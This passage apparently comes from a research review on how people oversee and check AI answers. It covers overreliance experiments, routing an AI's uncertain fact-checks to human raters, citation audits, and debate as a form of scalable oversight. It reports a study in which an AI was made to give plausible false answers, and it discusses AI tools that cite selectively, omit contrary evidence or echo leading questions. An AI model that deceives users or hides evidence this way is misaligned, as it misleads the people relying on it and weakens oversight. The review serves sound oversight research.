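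For the fifth comparison, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI. Of the 51 people using the AI, 27 ended up with a wrong answer from it and accepted it. None of them asked a second question about the cargo figure, which would have taken seconds. The other 24 had phrased their questions in a way that got a correct answer, so the 47% includes nobody who caught an error. This was only one comparison, chosen to make an old model fail, and newer AI search tools do give links.

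*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 917 people and a much better model, Gemini 3 Flash. Participants answered questions about news events from short videos, which they could watch. Two groups could also ask an AI that had processed the videos. For one of these groups, the AI answered honestly in the first two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third.

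The honest AI saved people about 10% of their time with videos under a minute long and 25% with longer ones. When the AI gave deceptive answers, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the questions right. People who had watched it scored five to nine percentage points lower than a group that had no AI. That comparison slightly overstates how much watching helped, because some of those who watched never asked the AI and so never saw its false answer. Few people used the videos to check the AI's answers. With short videos, the share who asked the AI and then watched rose from 8% when it was honest to 16% when it was deceptive, and with longer ones from 10% to 14%.

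People rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was honest, deceptive or absent. With the longer videos, they still saved 24% of their time when the AI was deceptive, so anyone measuring only speed and satisfaction would not have noticed that the answers had become false.

### Evidence on the same screen

*Show me the evidence* is a partial exception to these results. Its 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on each of eight claims and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Most did, and 64% opened both for every claim. They accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time and correct ones 73% of the time. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either rate, whereas the explanations tested by Si and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues made people accept more wrong answers.

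Having the evidence may have protected people from misleading explanations, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group had it. The experiment also made it unusually easy to reject the AI's verdict, because participants chose between using its prediction and doing more research. Someone who was unsure could choose more research without saying the AI was wrong. The researchers had changed the question to this form after people in early trials read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI.

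People read less when they were given an explanation. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given a written explanation. Reading less does not seem to have hurt them here, but someone who reads less of the evidence depends more on the explanation being right.

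## Giving fact-checkers the AI's evidence without its verdict

AI explanations have tended to make people accept wrong answers, and adding sources has not clearly fixed this. An overseer could instead show people the evidence the AI found and hide its conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, on a fact-checking task where the AI was more accurate than the people checking it. They combined it with routing, which used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and had people rate the rest.

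### The sentences and the AI that rated them

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, about phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes, reads "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

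To build the AI rater, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. The AI splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and picks out word-for-word quotes. It then explains what the quotes imply and rates each claim. It rates the whole sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate. In the paper's sample output, the AI splits a sentence about strawberries into two claims, that they contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. According to one quote, adults need 40 mg a day, and according to another, 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, so the AI rates both claims accurate.

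The AI does all this 50 times for every sentence. A program throws out runs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average, and the majority of those decides the rating. If *n*₁ runs say "accurate" and *n*₂ say "inaccurate", the AI's confidence is

*c* = max(*n*₁, *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

which lies between 0.5 and 1. With 20 runs for "accurate" and 13 for "inaccurate", the AI rates the sentence accurate with a confidence of 0.61.

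The human raters were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had no special skill in fact-checking. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) describes the arrangement as a sandwich because the AI is better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts. Researchers can therefore study people supervising an AI that outperforms them, and score everyone's answers against expert labels.

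### Sending the least confident ratings to people

In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences with no help from the AI, using their own online research. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority, which is also below the AI.)

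People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences in this table are calculated from the published ones:

| Who rates | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| People for the 280, AI for the rest | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |

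Routing a share *s* of the sentences to people adds *s*(*h* − *a*) to the AI's accuracy, where *h* and *a* are the probabilities that people and the AI are right on those sentences. Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but people need to rate only 15% of the sentences.

The AI alone made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125 were in sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident. Even perfect human raters would therefore have raised the whole system's accuracy to only about 93.5%. Disagreement among repeated runs is a good sign of uncertainty, but if the AI misreads the same web page in every run, the runs will agree and its wrong answer will count as confident.

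Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to confirm it on. The 89.3% is therefore probably a little high. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Nine ways of showing the AI's work

The second round compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group got no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

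- One group saw only the AI's search queries and the results they returned.
- Another saw these plus the quotes the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence score.
- The last saw two full write-ups side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

All the displays warned that the material could be misleading. Participants rated sentences with a confidence of up to 0.75, but the main results cover only the 280 at or below 0.62. These are the individual accuracies for three of the groups:

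| Shown to raters | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly improved people's overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was about the same as with no help.

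We can use the same figures to work out how many of the AI's mistakes each group would catch. The AI's verdict is wrong on about 40 of every 100 of these sentences. People with no help disagree with 24 of those wrong verdicts and 17 of the correct ones. With quotes, they disagree with 25 wrong verdicts and 13 correct ones. When the AI's reasoning and verdicts are added to the quotes, they disagree with 18 wrong verdicts and 8 correct ones. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 with no help, 1.2 with quotes and 1.0 with quotes, reasoning and verdicts. So the quotes made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, while the AI's verdicts mostly made them more willing to agree.

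On sentences the AI got wrong, people who saw only its verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people (p = 0.042), even though the score on every one of these sentences was 62% or less. Showing a verdict without a score, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but not quite significantly.

The opposed arguments produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though the drop from 67.3% could be chance. They didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. The experiment is a weak test of debate, and it did not cover longer debates with verified quotations.

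Search results alone were about as unhelpful, at 68.7%. So the benefit seems to come from the AI picking out the relevant lines, which would make sense if checkers spend much of their time finding them. But the difference between search results with and without quotes was not statistically significant. Quotes did significantly better than only two other displays, the opposing arguments and the verdict with a score.

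Multiple comparisons also weaken the p = 0.023 result. If nine displays had no effect and each was independently compared with no help, at least one would reach p = 0.023 or lower about 19% of the time. The pattern across the groups is more persuasive than that single result, because the drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes with the fullest displays was much clearer (p < 0.001).

### Why the quotes did no harm

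Even with the verdict hidden, the AI's judgement shapes what people see. The AI chose the displayed quotes in one of the runs that had reached its majority verdict, so one might expect them to pull people towards the AI's mistake when that verdict is wrong.

One reason they didn't, according to Jain and colleagues, is that the quotes may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Their results can't confirm this, because they counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, however good its evidence was. Suppose the AI finds a page that correctly lists Neptune's moons and then miscounts them. A rater who reads the page can correct the mistake. If the page is out of date, she will probably repeat its error. The 64.0% could be an average of many raters helped by good quotes and many others misled by bad ones. To separate these groups, someone would have to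 grade the quotes as well as the verdicts.

The AI was also trying to get the answer right. Fact-checkers would face a much harder test if it chose its quotes to defend a false sentence.

### Paying for accuracy

The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled a rater's hourly pay if at least 80% of her ratings were correct. The bonus had little effect on overall accuracy, which rose from 67.3% to 68.9% without help and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% with quotes. Both changes could be due to chance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

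Raters may have thought they couldn't earn the bonus, since the average rater scored well below 80% on these sentences. The bonus did raise unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, though the gain was barely significant. When both groups were offered a bonus, the advantage of quotes over no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. Motivated people may find for themselves some of what the quotes provide.

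### Accuracy per minute

Every kind of help made raters slower. The appendix charts the average time per sentence but doesn't give the numbers. Raters took longest with search results alone, and they also took much longer with the quotes than with no help. In the CSIRO experiment, reading an AI explanation was faster than reading an article, but people there had a short source in front of them. The Prolific raters could search the web themselves, so the AI's material may have added to their reading without replacing much of their searching. They also had no reason to hurry, because the researchers paid them by the hour and asked them to put quality before quantity.

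Quotes raised the number of correct ratings by 9%, from 67.3 to 73.3 per 100. They almost certainly also added more than 9% to the time each rating took, in which case people made fewer correct ratings per minute with quotes than without.

The comparison changes if the aim is to improve on ratings the AI has already made. The net gain is then the number of wrong verdicts a person corrects minus the number of correct ones they overturn. Unaided people gain 7 sentences per 100 and people with quotes gain 13, so quotes produce a larger gain per hour unless checking with them takes almost twice as long.

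The published totals give a rough idea of the speeds. Raters with quotes completed 14.8 ratings an hour in a follow-up round. Unaided raters managed 25.2 in the first round, but on the full set of sentences, most of which the AI found easy. If unaided people could keep up that pace on the hard ones, the results per hour would be:

| | Wrong verdicts caught | Correct verdicts overturned | Net gain |
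|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Search results and quotes | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

On these assumptions, quotes have a small advantage when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but lose this advantage if a missed error is even slightly worse. Harder sentences probably slow unaided people down, which would favour quotes. The study's case for quotes is based on accuracy per sentence, and it doesn't settle whether quotes help people catch more errors per minute.

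Routing saves far more time than any change to the display could. At the speeds above, collecting five unaided ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 381 hours, and the majority rating would be right about 81% of the time. Collecting five ratings with quotes for each of the 280 sentences routed to people would take 95 hours, and the combined system did better than the AI alone.

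### The combined system, and raters with more practice

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers reran the quotes condition with 264 people and let participants from earlier rounds return. The human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% from routing to unaided people.

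But the unaided ratings came from the first round, when people were new to the task. Some of the 264 had done it before, so the two-point improvement mixes the effect of the quotes with the effect of practice. A third round gives some idea of how large the practice effect is. It drew on the same pool again, with about 471 people in each of four conditions:

| Round and help | Accuracy of the combined system |
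|---|---|
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Follow-up to second round, quotes | 91.3% |
| Third round, no help | 90.3% |
| Third round, quotes | 90.5% |
| Third round, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third round, all of these plus confidence | 88.9% |

Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280, up from 67.3% in the second round. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

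Practice alone thus appears to account for perhaps half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The exact share is unclear because the third round used fewer ratings per sentence, which weakens a majority vote. It is also unclear how much individual raters had learned, because people who disliked the task or did it badly may have stopped coming back, and some had practised on fact-checking tasks for other Google teams.

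Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve. One plausible explanation is that quotes lead beginners to the right page, which experienced checkers can find themselves. If so, quotes might become useful again for claims that even experienced checkers can't research on their own. The sentences in this study were not that hard, since unaided crowd workers got most of them right.

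The harm from the fullest display is the better-supported finding, because it appeared among beginners, among people working for a bonus and, once confidence scores were included, among practised raters. Fact-checkers given an AI's complete output on its least certain cases will probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Routing with newer models

All these results come from one AI assistant, built on a model that is several generations old. Jain has since led two broader tests of routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini on eight sets of questions that included science, long texts and the detection of deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones, no better than chance on the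 deception tasks.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. The human majority was right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong on 12.7% of items, so combining their answers could have improved accuracy. Yet across 260 routing set-ups, the combined system averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was better alone.

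Routing did better on factual questions that require a web search, which are the closest match to the DeepMind task. The best of three routing rules, which the researchers chose using the test questions themselves, raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. For the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash, the gain was only 0.4 points.

Shi and colleagues also gave some raters up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each, which Sonnet had written without searching the web. On the search questions, which people could have looked up, the human majority was 26.3 points less accurate with this help than with none. Different people took part in each condition, and the records don't show whether they were assigned at random, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

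Neither follow-up tested quotes without a verdict, although Shi and colleagues call this kind of help a promising starting point. They propose trying it on answers the AI gets wrong with high confidence. In the DeepMind study, those were the roughly 125 mistakes that routing never sent to a person.

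## Whether cited sources support the claim, and what selective citing hides

The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study saw quotes that an AI had copied word for word from web pages. Chatbots usually give readers a sentence in the AI's own words instead, followed by a link. How useful that link is for checking the sentence depends partly on how the system attached it.

### How a system attaches a source

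Most systems search before they write. Software runs the search, numbers the pages it finds and adds their text to the model's input. The model puts these numbers in its answer, and the software turns each one into a link. If the software rejects any number or address that isn't on its list, the model can't cite a page that doesn't exist. The model can still misread a page, or write a sentence from memory and cite a related page for it.

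Other systems write first and look for support afterwards, and can then flag or rewrite any sentence they can't find support for. But a search for support tends to find sources that agree. If 20 pages discuss a claim and 17 of them reject it, the search may return only the other three, and the sentence will look well supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison of the two approaches found a trade-off between covering more statements and citing them correctly.

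A stricter method makes the model copy a passage word for word, and software then checks that the exact text appears on the page. This rules out invented quotations and saves the reader from searching for the relevant lines, but it doesn't detect whether the passage has lost its meaning out of context. For example, "the flyby found no new moons" would pass if the page contained "Nobody now believes that the flyby found no new moons". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of error in deep research systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In two such systems, 4% and 6% of the copied passages had lost context they needed.

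Some of the first AI systems to cite sources also quoted them. OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano et al., 2021) searched the web through a text-only browser and collected quotes as it read, so that raters could judge an answer without researching the question themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick et al., 2022) could quote only text that appeared verbatim in its source. Raters found that 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions and 67% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were both plausible and supported by the quote.

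### Measuring citations

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Suppose an AI writes five sentences about Neptune:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989. | A | The date of the flyby |
| 2. No other spacecraft has visited the planet. | A, B | A: only the flyby; B: the full claim |
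| 3. Its largest moon is Triton, and its year lasts about 165 of ours. | C, D | C: the moon; D: the year |
| 4. It has the fastest winds in the solar system. | None | |
| 5. Astronomers in Paris first saw it in 1846. | E | A first sighting in Berlin |

Sentences 1, 2 and 3 have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Of the six citations, A fails for sentence 2 and E fails for sentence 5, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

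Small changes in the rules alter these scores substantially. An auditor who ignores sentence 4 because it has no citation gets a recall of 75%. One who requires each page to support the whole sentence by itself also fails C and D, which lowers precision to 33%. Neither score measures whether the sentences are true. Sentence 4 is correct, but it lowers recall as much as sentence 5 does.

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of AI search, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four services. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of only 58.7%. Answers that raters found more useful tended to have worse citations.

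### Error rates in recent audits

Broken links are now a fairly small problem. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports and then tested the citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but an AI judge found that only 39% to 77% supported the facts in the sentence. The low end is probably too harsh, because the judge scored each page separately, as in the strictest count above, and a link at the end of a passage also counted as the citation for any uncited sentences before it.

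Citations got worse when the models searched more. The researchers limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Reports based on two calls presumably contain few citations, so the starting figures are uncertain, but both pass rates fell over most of the range. A person checking a more thoroughly researched report may therefore have more pages to read and find fewer of them useful for checking its claims.

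Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors begin in three open-source deep research systems, in which some AI agents search and take notes and an orchestrator assembles the report. Citation recall was 59%, 29% and 7%. In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents made mistakes in 4% of the passages they copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised several search results and 71% of those in the research notes. The researchers then gave the orchestrator copied passages instead of notes. In a test on 50 questions, precision rose from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%. The gain in recall is less certain because its standard errors were about four points.

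About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were in the citations rather than the content. In these cases, the material available to it supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and in tests of similar models. The links directly after claims supported 30% to 46% of them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% were supported only by pages that the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything it found.

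Other tests have given quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Three audits of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results also disagree. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, broke summaries for trending searches into 98,020 claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected summaries for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. The table also includes Webb's audit for Oumi:

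| Audit | Questions | Share with support in the cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 89% of claims |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 57% of statements with a citation |

The types of question probably explain part of the spread. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. All three audits used AI judges. In the health audit, the judge was usually too strict where its verdicts differed from people's, so the researchers raised the audit's figure from 47% to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%.

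The European Broadcasting Union used journalists instead. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to a summary by the German broadcaster DW, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 31% of more than 3,000 answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.

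AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. On 158 questions that Oumi tested before and after Google moved its summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their citations fell from 52% to 38%.

A failed citation is also only weak evidence that a claim is false. In Webb's figures, about 12% of unsupported claims came from summaries that got the question wrong, compared with about 6% of supported claims. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported a health summary and its score on criteria written by physicians. A checker who rejected every claim without a supporting link would reject many correct ones. She would also miss most of what was wrong with the health summaries, because 89% of the accuracy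 points they lost were for missing content.

### Pages found but not cited

An AI usually cites only some of the pages it finds. LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side, released about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, along with their search logs. The answers came from search-enabled models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Researchers compared the pages in each log with those cited in the answer and found that 30% of the answers cited nothing. For Google's Gemini models, the figure was 92%. On a typical question about current affairs, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar models each left about three relevant pages uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to leave out almost none, but the researchers suspect that most of the uncited pages were missing from the GPT-4o logs.

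How much an AI cites seems to be largely a design choice. In one study, different models added an estimated 0.19 to 0.45 citations for every extra page they visited, and this rate varied more among one company's models than between companies.

They mainly wanted to know whether publishers get credit for their work, so they counted the uncited pages but did not compare their contents. An uncited page might repeat a cited one or contradict the answer. In the newer logs that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT found an average of 43 pages per search-assisted reply and cited only about 13% of its search results.

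### When every citation is genuine

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and four find a benefit. An AI reports that the drug works and accurately quotes only those four. Citation precision and recall are both 100%, and a reader who opens every link can confirm every sentence.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 168 debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. Of the research tools compared, GPT-5's deep research mode gave the best-supported answers, with only 12.5% of relevant statements lacking support in any listed source. Yet 55% of its answers were one-sided, compared with 63% to 95% for the other tools. Many of the questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so one-sided answers were partly what the questions asked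 for.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled an informant who wants a particular decision and can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Quotations that software has matched to their source fit this description of evidence fairly well. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a reader can still reach the right decision if she assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

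Suppose a drug's effectiveness is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and its maker can either prove the number or stay silent. If readers assumed that silent makers' drugs had the average effectiveness of 50, every maker with a better drug would publish the proof. The drugs of those still silent would then average 25, so makers above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst had no reason to. In the same way, a reader who knows there were ten trials and sees four successes should assume that the other six failed.

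For this to work, she has to know what evidence the informant holds and which way the informant leans. Suppose instead that half of all makers have no proof to show, and let *s* be the effectiveness that readers infer from silence. The silent makers are those without proof, whose drugs average 50, and those with proof of a number below *s*, whose drugs average *s*/2. So

*s* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*s*/100) × (*s*/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *s*/100),

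which gives an *s* of about 41. A maker whose drug scores 30 can now stay silent and pass for one without proof.

People reading AI answers are usually in this position. They seldom know how many trials there were, and they can't tell whether the AI left a trial out or never found it. They may be able to guess which way the AI leans if it tends to agree with the wording of the question. But assuming the worst about every gap would lead them to reject many true claims.

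Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a rival informant can protect a reader who takes everything at face value. She will reach the right decision if, for every wrong one, some informant would prefer the right one and can produce the evidence for it. A competing drug company, for example, would gladly show her the six failed trials. Two chatbots that both tend to agree with the user lack the conflict of interest this requires, and two that use the same search engine may miss the same trials.

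### Debate with quotations that software has checked

Debate deliberately adds a second informant who argues against the first. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. In a debate, two people who could read the story each argued for one answer. In the comparison condition, the judge heard from a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted verbatim quotes so judges knew they were genuine. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

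Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, debate improved on it by about twice as much per word read as a single adviser did.

With a single adviser, 52% of errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% of errors involved an honest debater who missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge ended the debate before anyone could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Checking quotations fixes neither problem, because someone still has to find the contrary passage and the judge has to let the debate continue long enough to see it. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

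Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the judges also couldn't read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, and AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. AI judges were much more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotes than when they saw quotes and arguments together, because arguments in ordinary prose helped the side that was wrong. The DeepMind raters' results suggest something similar about hiding the AI's reasoning, although in the debate study each side chose its own quotes.

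Debate has had less effect in other settings. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used AI judges weaker than the debaters and told them not to trust any quotation that software hadn't matched to the article. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task, but it reliably improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. In the 2025 DeepMind experiment, raters could search the web themselves, and the one-round debate display didn't help them.

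Checked quotations also suit a short story unusually well, because the story contains all the relevant evidence, both debaters can read it, and nobody needs to ask whether it is reliable. On the web, software can confirm that a page contains a sentence but not that the page is reliable, so a quote from Thomas Germain's page about a hot-dog championship he invented would pass the check.

### Leaving the page to check the source

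A quick way to judge an unfamiliar page is to leave it and see what others have written about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University called this lateral reading in a 2017 study, in which they watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page to examine it, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers scanned the page briefly, then opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. They reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time.

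Those groups were small and differed in more than their reading habits, but people can learn the technique. In a 2022 study by Wineburg and colleagues, 271 high school students had six 50-minute lessons on it. They improved more at judging online material than 228 students in regular classes.

Lateral reading can't replace opening the cited page, because a reputable source may not support the claim. But it can help readers find missing evidence. Searching for failed trials of a drug, for example, takes a minute or two and may turn up ones an AI left out. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's AI summaries cited only 44% of the top five ordinary search results, so a reader who scrolled past the summary would have found, on average, two or three pages the AI had not cited. The ordinary results also scored slightly higher than the AI's sources on four of six measures of credibility.

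The habit helps less when other pages have copied the same mistake, or when an AI summary at the top of the search results repeats it, as Google's did with Germain's invented win.

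## Interface features that make checking faster or slower

Most users of AI search don't look at the sources that would let them check its claims. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one.

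The 1% is approximate because Pew counted only the first three cited links and reran the searches in April to find out what people had seen in March, when some summaries may have been different. Many searches need no checking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the click rate on ordinary results was still lower after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, which suggests that the drop doesn't simply reflect what people were searching for.

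A newer experiment shows that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) compared 396 US users who saw Google's summaries as usual with 374 whose browser extension removed them. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen reported that about 8% of all clicks went to citations inside the summaries. They don't say which searches that total covers, so the rate could be roughly three to ten clicks per 100 summaries, which is low but higher than Pew found.

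### References as decoration

Chatbot users don't seem much more willing to open sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chat systems 30 questions in July 2025 and examined the 1,517 references in the replies. All nine systems placed references within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. In repeated tests, Claude gave ten references every time, while DeepSeek averaged about two.

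The researchers scored each reference out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. Average scores ranged from 11.65 for Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT. None of these criteria covers whether the page supports the sentence that cites it, so a reference can score high without helping a reader check the claim.

Twelve students then used the systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations". All the references could be clicked, so this is their interpretation of how people treated them. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, but they clicked strikingly little given that their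 task was to judge accuracy.

Low click rates limit what better sources can achieve. Suppose people look at the evidence for a share *o* of claims, and catch a share *H*₁ of the errors when they look and *H*₀ when they don't. If they choose which claims to look at without regard to whether they are wrong, their error detection rate is

*H* = *oH*₁ + (1 − *o*)*H*₀.

In a hypothetical case where people catch 80% of errors when they check and 20% when they don't, those who check one time in ten catch 26% of errors overall. If they caught every error when they checked, the total would rise only to 28%, whereas checking half the time at the original 80% rate would raise it to 50%.

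### Showing sources without a click

Putting details of each source on the screen can get people to look at them. In an experiment reported in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people wrote a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot. Most of them could see source cards, each with a page title, site name and text snippet. When the cards were always visible, people moved the cursor over them 24 to 27 times on average, compared with four or five times when they had to unfold a list or hover over a citation to see them. Some of the extra hovers were probably accidental, since a visible card is easy to cross with a cursor. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every layout.

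For a follow-up, He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, required 372 people to cite at least four sources in their essays:

| Where source details appeared | Times people opened a source | Seconds spent reading sources | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded list | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Card on hovering | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |
| List below the answer | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar level with the text | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |

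People with hover cards must have cited most of their sources without opening them. Reading time averaged 15 to 20 seconds per opening in every layout, so the layout mainly affected how often people opened a source. When a preview was easy to see, people seem to have used it instead of the page. This works for a checker only if the preview contains the sentence that confirms or refutes the claim, which an ordinary search snippet often won't.

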